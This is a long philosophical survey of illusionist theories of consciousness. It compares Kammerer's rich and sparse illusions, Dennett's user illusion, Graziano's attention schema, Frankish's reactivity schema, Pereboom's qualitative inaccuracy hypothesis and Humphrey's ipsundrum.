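The pull may not be permanent, even though it has lasted so long. Gorbachev suggests that people might keep talking about phenomenal properties simply because doing so works so well. He compares this with scientific language, which people would find hard to give up even if they learned that God controlled everything at every moment. Training might break such a habit but have no effect on a mechanism built into the brain.

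### The eight patterns

The last column of the table gives a theory that seems to fit the pattern or, where none clearly fits, a comparison with perception. This column does not come from Gorbachev and Frankish.

| What introspection does | Where the error lies | Can the illusion end? | Hypothesis | Example or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a feel | Data | No | Introspection works like a faulty sense that always shows a feel | Pereboom's hypothesis |
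| Adds a feel | Data | Yes | Introspection shows a feel, but something could make it stop | A ringing in the ears that later goes away |
| Adds a feel | Interpretation | No | A built-in theory of the mind classifies sensory states as feels | Kammerer's own theory |
| Adds a feel | Interpretation | Yes | People apply a mistaken idea of felt qualities and could learn not to | Garfield's view |
| Leaves something out | Data | No | Introspection can only ever show complex states as simple | White light, in which nobody can see the component colours |
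| Leaves something out | Data | Yes | Introspection shows complex states as simple, but training could reveal their parts | A chord that a beginner hears as one sound |
| Leaves something out | Interpretation | No | People cannot help taking missing detail for a simple quality | Graziano's theory, if nobody could unlearn the mistake |
| Leaves something out | Interpretation | Yes | People take missing detail for a simple quality but could learn not to | Graziano's theory, as Kammerer reads it |

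Some of these placements are debatable. Garfield's view, for example, belongs where it is only if people can unlearn the mistaken idea.

The patterns in which the illusion can end must explain why illusionists, who have understood the supposed error for decades, are still inclined to make it. Illusionists can reply that understanding the error may not be what ends the illusion, or that nobody has yet understood it in enough detail. The two patterns in which simplified data are the whole error do not explain why such data would seem phenomenal. White light looks simple, but nobody thinks that this alone makes it seem to have a feel.

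### Rich and sparse illusions

Kammerer (2022), in *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?*, had already divided illusionist theories into two main groups. He starts with the difference between an illusion and a false belief, using the Müller-Lyer illusion as his example. Two equally long lines have small fins at their ends, which fold back along one line and spread outward from the other. The line with the outward fins looks longer, even to someone who has measured both. But someone who merely believed, without looking, that two lines differed in length would drop the belief on learning that they were equal.

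Psychologists call a process cognitively impenetrable if a person's beliefs do not affect it. Kammerer counts a process as fully impenetrable if new information does not change it in adulthood, either immediately or over a longer period. A process that people acquire in childhood can therefore qualify if adults cannot unlearn it.

In a *rich* illusion, an impenetrable process produces a false representation. The Müller-Lyer illusion is rich because vision itself presents the lines as unequal. In a *sparse* illusion, the impenetrable process produces a representation that is incomplete but not false. People naturally and systematically draw a false conclusion from it, but they can learn to stop.

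Kammerer compares rich illusions to lies of commission and sparse illusions to lies of omission. He takes his example of a sparse illusion from the philosopher David Armstrong. A magician places a woman on a lit stage in front of a dark background and covers her head with a black cloth. Spectators cannot see her head, and the less sophisticated ones may conclude that she has none. They mistake not seeing a head for seeing that there is no head. Spectators who know the trick still see no head, but they do not draw that conclusion.

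An illusion can also be neither rich nor sparse, for instance if people misjudge what they introspect because of their religious beliefs and not because anything is missing. Kammerer thinks that most, if not all, of the major illusionist theories fall into one of the two main groups:

- **Sparse:** Graziano's theory is the clearest case. Kammerer also puts Dennett here, because Dennett compares introspection to a computer's desktop, where simple icons stand for complex structures. Rey, Shabasson and Gary Drescher belong here too.
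- **Rich:** Pereboom's hypothesis, which Pereboom defends as an open possibility without endorsing it, and Kammerer's own theory. Humphrey's theory probably belongs here as well.

Dennett's place on the list is uncertain. He writes that people "involuntarily misinterpret" their introspective representations. If they could never learn to stop doing this, Kammerer would class his theory as rich.

Kammerer grants that sparse theories are easier to reconcile with evolution. Limited resources would explain why a brain keeps only a rough model of itself, but it is harder to see why a brain would evolve elaborate machinery that produces radically false reports.

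Sparse theories also make it easier to explain how anything could represent a feel if no feels exist. People who see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal are misapplying length, a property that real things have. A feel seems to be neither a misapplied real property nor, as Balog also objects, a combination of real ones. On a sparse theory, introspection represents only real features, and the non-existent feel is represented later, in people's beliefs. Kammerer thinks this is easier to explain, because what a belief is about may depend on its connections with other beliefs. But Balog's problem then arises for beliefs instead, since she doubts that such connections could give anyone the concept of a feel.

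### Kammerer's argument against sparse theories

Despite these advantages, Kammerer thinks that sparse theories fail:

1. If the illusion is sparse, people should be no more reluctant to accept that introspection gives an incomplete picture of their mental states, which are really physical, than to accept that other familiar representations are incomplete.
2. People are more reluctant to accept this about their mental states.
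3. So the illusion is not sparse.

Kammerer takes his comparisons from the sparse theorists. Dennett uses desktop icons and the cuteness of babies, which is really a tendency to produce certain reactions in people. Graziano uses white light, which looks pure although it is a mixture of colours. Kammerer notes that educated adults easily accept these facts. But although he is a convinced physicalist, he finds it incredibly hard to think that what he attends to in his own experience is physical.

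He also cites the survey of philosophers' views on physicalism, in which 23% of the 3,226 respondents thought zombies were possible and another 36% thought they were conceivable though not possible. Together these groups are far larger than the group that opposed physicalism, so many philosophers who accept physicalism seem to have intuitions that go against it.

A rich theory would explain the reluctance. On such a theory, introspection presents a feel that is not there, so neuroscience contradicts introspection, and no further information will reconcile them. If introspection only left out the physical nature of experience, neuroscience would supply what was missing, and people should eventually see how the two fit together.

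Sparse theorists can reply that icons and white light are only analogies, and that something else makes the case of the mind harder. Kammerer asks them to say what it is, and he thinks the likely answers turn the theory into something else:

- People might be unable to stop inferring that nothing lies behind the simple picture. An impenetrable process would then end in a false representation, which makes the illusion rich.
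- Introspection might present its own picture as complete. That would itself be false, so the illusion would again be rich.
- People might also have religious or philosophical beliefs that make them resist physicalism. If information can change these beliefs, Kammerer doubts that they explain such a persistent reluctance. If it cannot, the theory now includes a rich illusion at the level of belief.

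The white-light example suggests another answer, that people may resist physicalism about experience partly because nobody has yet explained in detail how a brain produces reports of a reddish feel. According to Graziano, most people rejected Newton's theory of colour when he first proposed it, and today's easy acceptance came only after the theory had succeeded. Resistance to physicalism might fade in the same way once there is a detailed explanation.

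Kammerer could point out that most people who accept that icons are schematic could not explain how a computer stores a file. But they know that engineers can, and nobody can explain the reddish feel in that way. On this account, the reluctance persists even though the false inference could be corrected. It is too early to tell whether a full explanation would correct it.

### Testing the argument with the Müller-Lyer lines

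The Müller-Lyer lines are a rich illusion by Kammerer's definition, so they show what to expect from one. Someone who measures the lines with a ruler accepts at once that they are equal, although they still look unequal. Kammerer attributes resistance to physicalism to the same kind of conflict, in which new information contradicts an impenetrable representation. Yet scholars are divided over physicalism and not over the length of the lines.

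The argument against sparse theories therefore seems to work against rich theories too. If the illusion of consciousness were like the Müller-Lyer illusion, people should accept that it is an illusion just as readily, but they do not.

Kammerer can answer by distinguishing what people believe from how things appear to them. As a physicalist, he already accepts the correction, but he still cannot see how *this*, the thing he is attending to, could be physical, just as nobody can make the two lines look equal. By contrast, a spectator who knows the headless woman trick can think of what she sees as a woman with a covered head without feeling any conflict. Kammerer's own difficulty is therefore some evidence for a rich illusion, though he is only one person and his theory may influence what he reports. The survey is much weaker evidence, because it mostly records what philosophers believe to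 be true or possible, and people can accept the truth while still having a rich illusion.

People can measure the lines with a ruler, which they trust more than their eyes. Frankish argues that introspection offers no such check on itself, and physicalists and dualists disagree about whether examining the brain provides one. Without rulers, people might well still be arguing about the lines. But a sparse theorist can also appeal to the lack of a check. At the magic show, someone can lift the cloth and show the head, but there is no obvious way to do the same for an experience.

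In other work, Kammerer treats the richness of the illusion as only part of the answer. In *The illusion of conscious experience* (2019), he says that illusionism strikes most people as uniquely counterintuitive and seems almost impossible to consider seriously. Explaining why this illusion is so much harder to doubt than any other is known as the illusion meta-problem. Kammerer argued that existing illusionist theories probably could not solve it, and he offered a new theory of introspection that might. He would not have needed a special theory if every rich illusion were this hard to doubt.

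### How the two classifications fit together

Gorbachev treats Kammerer's distinction between sparse and rich theories as one about conceptuality. On a sparse theory, people apply concepts to incomplete data and the concepts cause the error, while on a rich theory the data are already false. This reading suits Pereboom's hypothesis but not Kammerer's own theory, which is rich even though it holds that introspection applies a naive theory of the mind. The error in a rich illusion can come from either the concepts or the data, provided that new information cannot correct it.

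Positiveness does not match Kammerer's distinction exactly either. He also counts an illusion as rich if introspection presents a state as *lacking* a feature it has, such as a physical nature. This differs from adding a felt quality, but it is also more than leaving something out, just as labelling hilly ground "flat" on a map is more than omitting the contour lines.

People can sometimes dispel a cognitively impenetrable illusion, because impenetrability means only that information cannot remove it. Covering the fins makes the Müller-Lyer lines look equal, although no argument does. Meditation or a drug might similarly stop an introspective process that philosophical argument cannot influence. If so, the introspective illusion could be both rich and dispellable.

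These differences limit what Kammerer's argument can show. People's reluctance to accept that experience is physical is evidence, at most, that information cannot easily correct the error. It does not show whether introspection adds a feel or leaves out the mechanism. If introspection only left things out, but adults could never stop drawing the wrong conclusion, Kammerer would call this a rich illusion, while on Gorbachev's definition it would still be a negative distortion. Kammerer's argument gives sparse theorists no reason to reject this possibility, and accepting it would let them keep one of the main attractions of their theories, that the brain needs only a rough model of itself and not a false one.

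## Distortion by a simplified model of the mind

Several illusionist theories start from the idea that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own activity, and that people mistake this model for the whole truth. The idea is older than illusionism. Armstrong (1968) used a version of it in *The headless woman illusion and the defence of materialism* to answer an objection to materialism, the view that mental processes are physical processes in the brain.

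### Armstrong's headless woman

One objection to materialism was that pains do not appear to be events in nerve cells, just as sounds do not appear to be vibrations in the air. Materialists must therefore admit that introspection gives people the illusion that materialism is false. Armstrong compared this illusion to the headless woman trick, in which spectators do not see the woman's head and so think they see that she has none. He thought that people naturally pass in this way from "I do not perceive that X is Y" to "I perceive that X is not Y".

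This step is often harmless. Someone who looks into a small, well-lit room and sees nobody can fairly claim to have seen that the room was empty, because a person in it would have been visible. The step fails at the magic show because the spectators would not see the head even if it were there. If Armstrong is right, introspection is like the magic show. A woman who attends to her toothache does not notice nerve cells firing, so the ache seems to her to be something else. But she would not notice them even if the ache consisted entirely of nerve cells firing, so materialists should expect the illusion.

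This removes an argument against materialism without supplying one for it, since dualists also think that introspection shows no nerve cells. It also explains only a negative belief. The spectators think that the woman lacks a head, but they do not think that she has something else in its place. The woman with toothache believes that her ache is not physical, and she also believes that it hurts in a particular way. Armstrong's trick explains the first belief and leaves the hurt alone. That is enough for a weak illusionist, and Kammerer puts Armstrong in that group in *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?*

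### Dennett's user illusion

Dennett compared introspection to a computer desktop, which hides the machine's workings behind pictures that look nothing like them. A document appears as a sheet of paper, which lets someone who knows nothing about circuits move it or delete it. Dennett called this a user illusion, and he thought that the brain produces one about itself. Such an illusion can be useful, because someone deciding whether to touch a hot pan again needs to know that it hurt last time, not which nerve fibres fired.

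Scientific American's *Is Consciousness Real?* treats the claim that awareness gives people a cartoonish version of what the brain does as neither novel nor controversial. It objects only to Dennett's calling consciousness an illusion. The objection is reasonable, because a crude representation can still be real. Computer icons are crude, but they exist as patches of light on a screen. A realist can say that felt qualities are also real, even though they give a poor idea of the brain processes behind them.

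Dennett's answer depends on his claim that the brain contains no screen and nobody watching one. The psychologist Blackmore (2024) recalls Dennett's complaint that scientists and philosophers say they have given up dualism but still imagine an "audience of one" somewhere in the head, who watches the stream of consciousness and gives instructions. Dennett called the place where this audience sits the Cartesian theatre, and materialists who still believe in it Cartesian materialists.

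Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, sets out the argument against the idea that the mind contains an inner show of qualities. The eyes convert light into neural signals. To produce an inner show, the brain would have to convert those signals into qualities. For the qualities to affect what the person says and does, something would then have to convert them back into neural signals. This would be like recording a video signal by playing it on a monitor and filming the screen, when it is simpler to plug the recorder into the source. If nothing converted the qualities back, the show would have no effect on the person's speech or behaviour.

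Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, asks, once something reaches consciousness, "then what happens?" If it affects memory, planning, emotion and speech, neural signals can produce these effects directly. The user of the user illusion is then the whole person rather than a spectator inside. Critics reply that an illusion still needs someone to whom things appear, which is a difficulty for every version of the distortion thesis.

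Without the argument against the theatre, the desktop comparison supports realism about as well as illusionism. That argument works best against the view that qualities are separate from neural signals. A physicalist who thinks that the hurt *is* a pattern of neural signals doesn't need those signals to be converted into anything else, and can accept everything Dennett says about simplification.

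### What the brain might record about its own attention

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, proposes a more specific account of what the brain's model of itself contains. He and a colleague first put forward this account, the attention schema theory, in 2011. Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, explains it using the example of a man called Bob who is looking at an apple.

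Bob says there is a red apple in front of him. To explain his statement, a neuroscientist would trace the process from the light entering his eyes to a model of the apple in his visual system, then to the networks he thinks with, and finally to his speech muscles. The visual model is automatic, so Bob cannot choose to see a banana. It is also simplified, since the apple reflects a complicated spectrum of light that the eyes and brain compress into a colour.

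Bob then adds that he has a subjective experience of the apple. Graziano thinks that this remark needs the same sort of explanation. Bob can report only what some network in his brain encodes and passes on. For example, he cannot describe the pattern of blood flow in his brain by introspecting, because the networks for thought and speech receive no information about it. So having experiences would not be enough to explain why Bob claims to have them. Something in his brain must represent him as having an experience, and the puzzle is what that representation is a model of.

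Graziano proposes that the brain keeps a running model of its own attention, which he calls the attention schema. The brain encodes many pieces of information at once, and these compete for signal strength. When Bob attends to the apple, the signals that represent it become stronger and have more effect on the rest of his brain. On Graziano's account, the schema helps the brain control this process, because a controller works better if it has a model of what it controls. The brain's model of the arm also helps with control, and it leaves out many details. With his eyes closed, Bob can tell that his arm is raised and that it has a joint in the middle, but not where its blood vessels run.

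The attention schema is just as rough. It leaves out the neurons, how they suppress one another's signals, and the pathways through the cortex, because these details would not help Bob steer his attention. It instead describes "an amorphous, mental essence, a mind vividly possessing something in the moment". Bob's thinking draws on this description and the description of the apple, and he concludes that he is conscious of the apple. He is not conscious of the schema itself, which only supplies the information behind what he believes and says.

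A machine would also claim to be aware if its speech system drew on this kind of model of its own attention. Suppose the model described a mind in possession of an apple and included nothing about processors. If someone asked whether the machine merely handled data about the apple, the most accurate answer it could give from the information available to it would be that it was also aware of the apple. Graziano accepts this consequence and writes that Bob could just as well be an artificial neural network.

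### The evidence from attention

Even if the brain has a model that describes Bob as conscious, it is not obvious how anyone could find out what the model represents. Graziano again starts with the example of an arm. With his eyes closed, Bob can describe the shape of his arm roughly correctly, and his reports change when the arm moves. Experimenters can mislead him about where his arm is, and people often still feel an arm after it has been amputated. But these errors do not suggest that the model represents something other than an arm.

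Similarly, Graziano argues, whatever lies behind Bob's talk of experience should be able to affect neurons, resemble experience as Bob describes it, at least in outline, and change when his reports change. Graziano thinks attention has all three properties. He points to a century of research in which attention and reported awareness go together. People often fail to notice things in plain view when attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. If Bob says he was not conscious of a road sign, he almost certainly paid it no attention.

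Attention and awareness can occur separately, although Graziano says that this is difficult to arrange in a laboratory. He cites several experiments on attention without awareness, including work by Robert Kentridge and colleagues on blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain respond to things they say they cannot see. These experiments are evidence that awareness is not simply attention. The results are consistent with Graziano's theory, because a model of attention can be wrong about attention, just as the model of the arm can be wrong about the arm. But someone who thinks that awareness is attention plus some further ingredient would expect the same results, so the experiments do not show that the missing ingredient is a model.

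Graziano tentatively places the attention schema at the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet towards the back of each side of the brain. He bases this on his laboratory's work, including a 2014 study of how people attribute awareness to themselves and to others. Linking these two tasks fits a wider proposal in *Toward a standard model of consciousness* (Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues, 2019) that people's understanding of consciousness may come partly from an implicit theory of mind, the everyday ability to work out what others see and think. But even if one region handles both tasks, its location is little evidence of what the schema describes, and Graziano says the location is not important to his argument.

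The distortion thesis depends on what the model describes. To support it, experimenters would have to show that the brain represents its own attention separately from attending, and that changing this representation while attention stays the same changes what people claim about their experience. They would also have to show that the representation describes awareness as some kind of essence. For this last point Graziano relies mainly on how people talk about experience, which is what his theory is meant to explain. His claim that the model exists to help steer attention suggests a more independent test. If it is right, people should be worse at steering their attention when they attend to something without being aware of it. That result would be evidence that awareness involves a model used for control, though a realist could still say that the model describes something that really has a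 feel.

### Six kinds of illusionism

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano uses "illusionism" very broadly, for any theory on which consciousness is not exactly what people think it is. The brain's models are never perfectly accurate, so he thinks some form of illusionism is almost certainly true. He compares what people say about consciousness to a photograph of a house, photocopied too many times. It would be silly to conclude that there is a tiny, flat, smudged house somewhere, but it would also be wrong to conclude that there is no house. He suggests that "caricature" might be a better word than "illusion".

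He then sets out six hypotheses about what lies behind the picture.

| Hypothesis | What the brain's model represents | Graziano's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Magical mind | A real, intangible feeling that the brain produces | Unlikely |
| Hard illusionism | Nothing at all | Unlikely, since evolution would hardly favour models of things that do not exist |
| Illusionist integrated information theory | The degree to which the brain combines its information into a whole | Possible, but it is unclear what use such a model would be |
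| Illusionist global workspace theory | The workspace, a system that broadcasts selected information across the brain | Promising, because the workspace largely determines behaviour and a model of it would help to control it |
| Attention schema theory | Attention | His own theory |
| Deep illusionism | Deep, selective processing, which involves attention, the workspace and integration | A proposed synthesis of the three theories above |

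Integrated information theory and global workspace theory, in their usual forms, are not illusionist theories of consciousness. According to Graziano, both try to explain how brain activity gives rise to a feeling, a step he calls Arrow A, but neither explains how the feeling then affects neurons so that people can think and talk about it, which he calls Arrow B. He argues that adding a model solves this problem. Neurons could detect the workspace, for example, and the feeling would be only how the model describes it.

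Arrow B is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that feelings are something more than brain processes. It is a much smaller problem for physicalists such as Balog, who think that feelings are brain processes, since brain processes affect neurons all the time. Graziano leaves little room for these physicalists when he writes that the only broad kinds of explanation left are "magic and illusionism". But most of them would agree that introspection simplifies, which makes them illusionists in his broad sense.

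Illusionism in the broad sense is almost certain because it claims much less. By the same standard, the brain's model of the apple is an illusion too, but that is no reason to doubt that the apple exists. So it is unclear whether Graziano denies that experiences have phenomenal properties. Beghetto (2024), in *The Realist Dilemma*, lists him among the weak illusionists, who do not deny this. Kammerer, in *Can you believe it?*, treats him as a strong illusionist and quotes his 2016 remark that "consciousness doesn't happen". Graziano's rejection of "hard illusionism" does not settle the matter, because strong illusionists such as Frankish also think that introspection tracks something real, namely quasi-phenomenal properties.

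### Frankish's reactivity schema

Frankish's own account resembles Graziano's but differs in what the brain models. *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (Frankish, 2024) starts from the reactions that a stimulus sets off. When someone sees a ripe banana, the brain adjusts the systems that control attention, expectation, motivation and emotion, among many others. Heartbeat and breathing may change, and the senses that monitor the body register these changes and cause further reactions. The pattern varies from person to person. For example, someone who gets violently ill from bananas may react slightly differently to yellow things in general.

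When the effects spread widely enough, the stimulus becomes what Dennett called famous in the brain. Frankish holds that this fame is the experience of yellow, rather than its cause. An animal that cannot introspect can therefore have conscious experiences, although it will never come to believe that they have private, indescribable qualities.

Humans do come to believe this, and Frankish thinks the reason is that the brain also monitors the reactions and produces a simplified summary of them, which Closer To Truth calls a "reactivity schema". The summary leaves out nearly all the detail but keeps the overall shape of the reactions, so a person can recognize the yellow pattern, compare it with others and find it closer to orange than to blue. Such a summary would be useful to social creatures, since one person could try a new fruit and tell the others that it is bitter. Frankish introduces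 this evolutionary story with "I suspect", and he supports it by pointing to the summary's usefulness, not to experiments.

The summary would have several of the features people attribute to qualia. It has no parts that a person could describe, so it seems impossible to put into words. People are not aware of the monitoring that produces it, so it seems directly present. It can also seem powerful, because the reactions it summarizes include emotions and urges. According to Frankish, people therefore take it for an inner quality presented directly to a private self.

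Frankish's account explains the differences between experiences better than Graziano's does. Attention to a banana and attention to a toothache are the same kind of process, so a model of attention would describe them in much the same way. Graziano therefore has to explain the difference between seeing yellow and being in pain mainly through the brain's models of the banana and the tooth. On Frankish's account, the summaries themselves differ, because yellow things and bad teeth set off very different reactions.

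The account also applies to after-images, which Place used to show the difficulty that felt qualities pose for a physical theory. If you stare at a deep purple-blue patch for a minute and then look at a white wall, the wall looks yellow. Frankish explains that the eye has adapted to purple-blue light, so the white wall sets off the reactions that a yellow surface normally would. Knowing about the after-image does not stop these reactions, because they are rapid and automatic.

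Yellowness appears to be on the wall, even if it is really a summary of what happens inside the viewer. According to Closer To Truth, Frankish explains this by proposing that the brain binds the introspective information to its representation of the object. People then perceive the object itself as having a potent quality that reflects what it means to them. An apple's redness, for example, would partly reflect what the apple offers, such as food. Frankish still thinks that apples really are red, but in the way that some substances really are poisonous. Chemically different substances count as poisons because of what they do to us, and physically different surfaces count as red for the same kind of reason. The mistake is to think that the apple also has a simple, purely qualitative redness.

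Dennett's example of the cuteness of babies makes Frankish's proposal more plausible because it is a familiar case of people projecting a reaction onto an object. But cuteness does not strike anyone as a hard problem for science, so projection alone does not explain why redness seems to be one.

### Whether leaving things out is enough

The theories in this section must explain how a simplified model could make someone believe in a reddish feel. Tom Clark, Frankish's opponent in *Phenomenal Consciousness*, doubts that any illusionist can do this. He asks on what basis people would describe their experiences as having qualities if nothing like a quality had ever appeared to them.

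Graziano compares the attention schema with the brain's model of the arm, which leaves out bones and muscles as thoroughly as the schema leaves out neurons. He imagines a mystic who decides that Bob has an invisible arm "made of ghost essence", and expects readers to find this ridiculous. But if a missing mechanism were enough to make people believe in an essence, belief in ghostly arms would be common. Graziano could reply that people can also see and touch their arms, which corrects the model, while nobody can see or touch attention. This is a good explanation of why the mistake about attention lasts, but not of why people make that particular mistake. Someone who knew nothing about anatomy might think an arm was solid all the way through, but it is harder to see why she would think it was ghostly.

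Graziano's attention schema leaves things out, but it also describes a mental essence. Kammerer quotes an earlier version in which it describes awareness as "a fluidic substance". He seems undecided about whether this makes the schema incorrect. In *Can you believe it?* he calls it fallacious because nothing in the brain matches what it describes. In *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?* he classifies it as incomplete but not incorrect, and adds that Graziano confirmed this reading in conversation. If the schema really describes an essence or a substance, the verdict in *Can you believe it?* is more convincing, and the theory should not be grouped with those on which introspection only leaves things out.

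A brain could end up representing something that does not exist without having evolved special machinery for producing falsehoods, because simplifying something often does more than delete detail. A statistician who replaces the sizes of a thousand households with an average of 2.4 people only means to summarize them, but someone who took the average for the size of a real household would have a new false belief. The brain's compression of a light spectrum into a colour may be a similar case.

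The average is still a number, though, like the sizes it summarizes. By analogy, a summary of someone's reactions to a tomato should record things like how strong and pleasant they are, and how much they resemble her reactions to an orange. It is not obvious why a set of such values should seem to be a reddish feel. Frankish would say that nothing more is needed, because he thinks that someone with all the beliefs and other reactions that direct acquaintance with a quality would cause would be under the illusion of being acquainted with one. But those beliefs would have to include the belief in a quality, which the summary was supposed to explain.

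Kammerer also argues that a strong disposition to believe in experience, such as the one Graziano's schema might produce, would not explain why illusionism seems absurd. He is very confident that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine being wrong, for instance because he is dreaming. When he looks at a friend's red dress and tries to suppose that he only *seems* to be having an experience of it, he can hardly make sense of the idea, because seeming to have the experience appears to be enough for having it. People who rejected Newton's theory of colour could still understand what it would mean for white light to differ from how it looked.

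Kammerer considers whether belief in experience might have become an assumption that people cannot think without, as the belief that space is Euclidean once did. He answers that even before anyone had worked out another geometry, people could vaguely suppose that reality was not as it appeared, and Kant more or less did so. He finds that even such a vague supposition seems incoherent in the case of experience.

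Frankish's account may explain why people feel that they cannot be mistaken about their own experience. He compares a report of how things seem to a fire alarm that plays a recording of someone shouting that the alarm is going off. The recording cannot be wrong, because playing it is part of the alarm going off. Similarly, a readiness to say that a banana seems yellow is part of the reaction to yellow things, so anyone who says so sincerely is right to that extent.

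Kammerer objects to proposals of this kind that a certainty illusionists can accept is too harmless to explain why people find illusionism absurd. Frankish could say that people confuse two claims. Because they cannot easily be wrong that the banana seems yellow to them, they conclude that they cannot be wrong that a yellow feel is present. But a model that merely leaves out detail does not explain why people would find this mistake in reasoning so hard to stop making.

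## Distortion by adding qualities that are not there

If the brain's model of itself only left things out, it would be hard to explain why an experience seems to have a felt quality. Some illusionists therefore suppose that the brain adds the quality, by representing its own states as having a property that nothing has. They can then explain the judgement "my experience has a reddish feel" directly, as an effect of that representation. But they have to explain how the brain came to produce such a representation, and why evolution did not eliminate it.

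### An error like the one about colour

Derk Pereboom's version of the thesis starts from an old view about colour. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, vision arguably presents the skin as having a redness that resembles the viewer's sensation of red. The skin reflects some wavelengths more than others, but nothing on it resembles a sensation. If so, vision is wrong about every coloured surface anyone has seen, though it is very good at telling tomatoes from cucumbers. In Frankish's account, Pereboom suggests that introspection may make the same kind of mistake about sensations, presenting them as having qualitative natures that they lack. Pereboom calls this the qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis.

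The mistake about colour is universal, so nobody has an accurate view of colour to compare with the false one. It also does little harm, because surfaces that look red do have something in common, at least in their effects on us. Pereboom can say the same about pain. According to Kammerer, he distinguishes the "ordinary" content of a concept such as pain from its "edenic" content, a term that recalls a Garden of Eden where everything is as it appears. The ordinary content is a property that some brain states have, while the edenic content is the hurt as introspection presents it, which no state has. A woman who says "I am in pain" can therefore be right in the ordinary sense even though she is wrong in the edenic sense.

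The comparison is weaker in one respect, which brings back Balog's objection. The redness that vision wrongly attributes to the tomato is at least supposed to resemble something real, the sensation, but the redness that introspection wrongly attributes to the sensation would resemble nothing.

Pereboom claims only that his hypothesis is an open possibility, meaning that nobody can rule it out. That is enough for his defence of physicalism against arguments that rely on how experience appears, such as Jackson's argument about Mary. If introspection might be misrepresenting her first experience of red, what she seems to learn from that experience might not be a fact, and the argument fails.

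An illusionist has to show this, or at least make it likely, and the comparison with colour helps little. Scientists concluded that surfaces lack sensation-like colours by studying surfaces and light. Pereboom thinks his hypothesis seems less credible than the one about colour because introspection allows no similar check. He also concedes that it "resists imaginative conception". We can imagine a tomato without the redness it seems to have, but can hardly imagine a sensation of red without its redness.

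### Why experience seems to reveal its own nature

Part of this difficulty may come from the sense that nothing about an experience is hidden from the person having it. Someone who knows that a triangle is a closed shape with three sides knows its essence, or what it most basically is. Someone looking at the tomato may be able to describe the reddish feel only by saying "it is *that*", and still seem to know completely what *that* is. The corresponding thesis, called revelation, is that having an experience puts a person in a position to know the essence of its phenomenal property.

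Revelation is incompatible with standard physicalism. If a pain's hurt is the firing of certain nerve fibres, its essence is physical, and feeling the pain does not reveal that essence. Yet many physicalists find revelation intuitive, so they need to explain why it seems true if it is false. Liu (2020), in *Explaining the Intuition of Revelation*, examines whether Pereboom's hypothesis can explain this. It seems able to, because if introspection always presents a toothache as hurting, people will think they learn that it hurts by having it. If introspection never presents the toothache in any other way, they will also think that the hurt is its essence.

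Liu argues that the explanation fails, for a reason that depends on what an introspective representation is. If it is a belief, a woman with toothache is in a brain state that has no felt hurt, and she falsely believes that it has one. But experiencing a state as hurting seems different from believing that it hurts, and on this account she could not tell the difference from the inside. Liu credits this objection to Daniel Stoljar, who raised it in a 2013 article on Pereboom's hypothesis. Liu adds that the belief would have no obvious cause. It does not rest on a misleading experience, because on this account there isn't one. Inattention would not explain it, since no amount of attention would show her the nerve cells. Expectation would not explain it either, because she would first need the concept of a hurt, and people usually get that concept by being hurt.

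Pereboom prefers to treat the representation as a second experience, which presents the toothache as hurting and causes the false belief. But this second experience has no feel either, and Liu doubts that an experience without a feel could create the impression of one. The woman's awareness of her toothache also seems to have its own feel, so Pereboom has another illusion to explain. He allows for a third state that misrepresents the second, but avoids an endless series by saying that at some level the woman merely believes she is representing a mental state, and that this belief has no distinctive feel. Liu replies that three states without a feel are no better than one, and that the final belief would still need the explanation that the first account could not give. Liu notes that Stoljar also finds it controversial that introspection works through experiences of experiences. Liu concludes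 that if physicalists have no good explanation of the intuition, the best explanation is that revelation is true.

Liu may have overlooked an option. Vision's representation of the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal differs from a belief because measuring the lines does not change it, and a psychologist can establish that without asking whether the representation has a feel. Introspection might similarly contain a representation of a hurt that persists despite contrary evidence and is neither a belief nor a felt experience. The woman could then distinguish experiencing from believing, because the representation and the belief would respond differently to evidence. The series of extra states would also not arise, since the first representation would not need a feel to affect what she believes. This answer meets only part of Liu's objection, because it does not explain how the brain came to represent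 a hurt at all.

Liu's own explanation has a problem too. If the revealed essence is not physical, Liu must explain how a feeling could affect what people say, which is Graziano's Arrow B problem.

### Humphrey's loops and the impossible triangle

Unlike Pereboom, Nicholas Humphrey gives an account of the brain activity behind the illusion and of how it evolved. Marcinčinová (2024), in *Phenomenal Consciousness as an Evolutionary Invention*, traces this account through his books and articles. The account relies on a distinction between perception and sensation, inspired by the philosopher Thomas Reid. Perception represents the outside world, such as a thorn on a stem, while sensation represents what is happening at the person's own sense organs and how the person feels about it.

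Humphrey thinks that sensation began as a bodily reaction that was also an evaluation, as when an animal might have recoiled from something harmful on its skin. Over the course of evolution, the reaction became internal and private. Signals began to loop between the sensory and motor regions of the brain, which stretched the response to a brief stimulus into what Humphrey calls a "thick moment" of experience. This looping activity can settle into an attractor, a pattern that a system falls into and returns to after a small disturbance, such as the swing of a clock's pendulum.

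Humphrey named this pattern the "ipsundrum" and compared it with the Gregundrum, an object that looks like an impossible triangle only from the right angle. A neuroscientist who recorded the ipsundrum would see unremarkable, repetitive activity, but the animal that monitors this activity from within gets the impression of a felt quality. The comparison helps illusionists explain why brain research never finds that quality, just as someone who walks around the Gregundrum will not find an impossible triangle.

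But Humphrey's theory describes the loops in more detail than it describes how introspection monitors them. Groups of nerve cells in the brainstem also fire in repeating patterns to keep a person breathing, and nobody supposes that every such rhythm creates a felt quality. Humphrey can reply that introspection does not monitor all of them, but then much of the explanation depends on what introspection does with the loops. Drawing lines from the viewer's eye to the ends of the Gregundrum's beams shows why they appear to meet. Humphrey has no comparable account of how a repeating pattern comes to seem like pain. Marcinčinová notes that Humphrey rejects the ipsundrum analogy in his latest book, *Sentience* (2023).

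### Whether the illusion has a function

Humphrey answers Kammerer's worry about evolution by arguing that the apparent qualities are themselves an advantage. They change what an animal cares about, rather than giving it a new skill as memory does. People who enjoy their sensations want to go on living, which Humphrey thinks is a stronger motive than an instinct to survive. They also project the qualities of their sensations onto the night sky or a field of flowers, and so find the world worth exploring.

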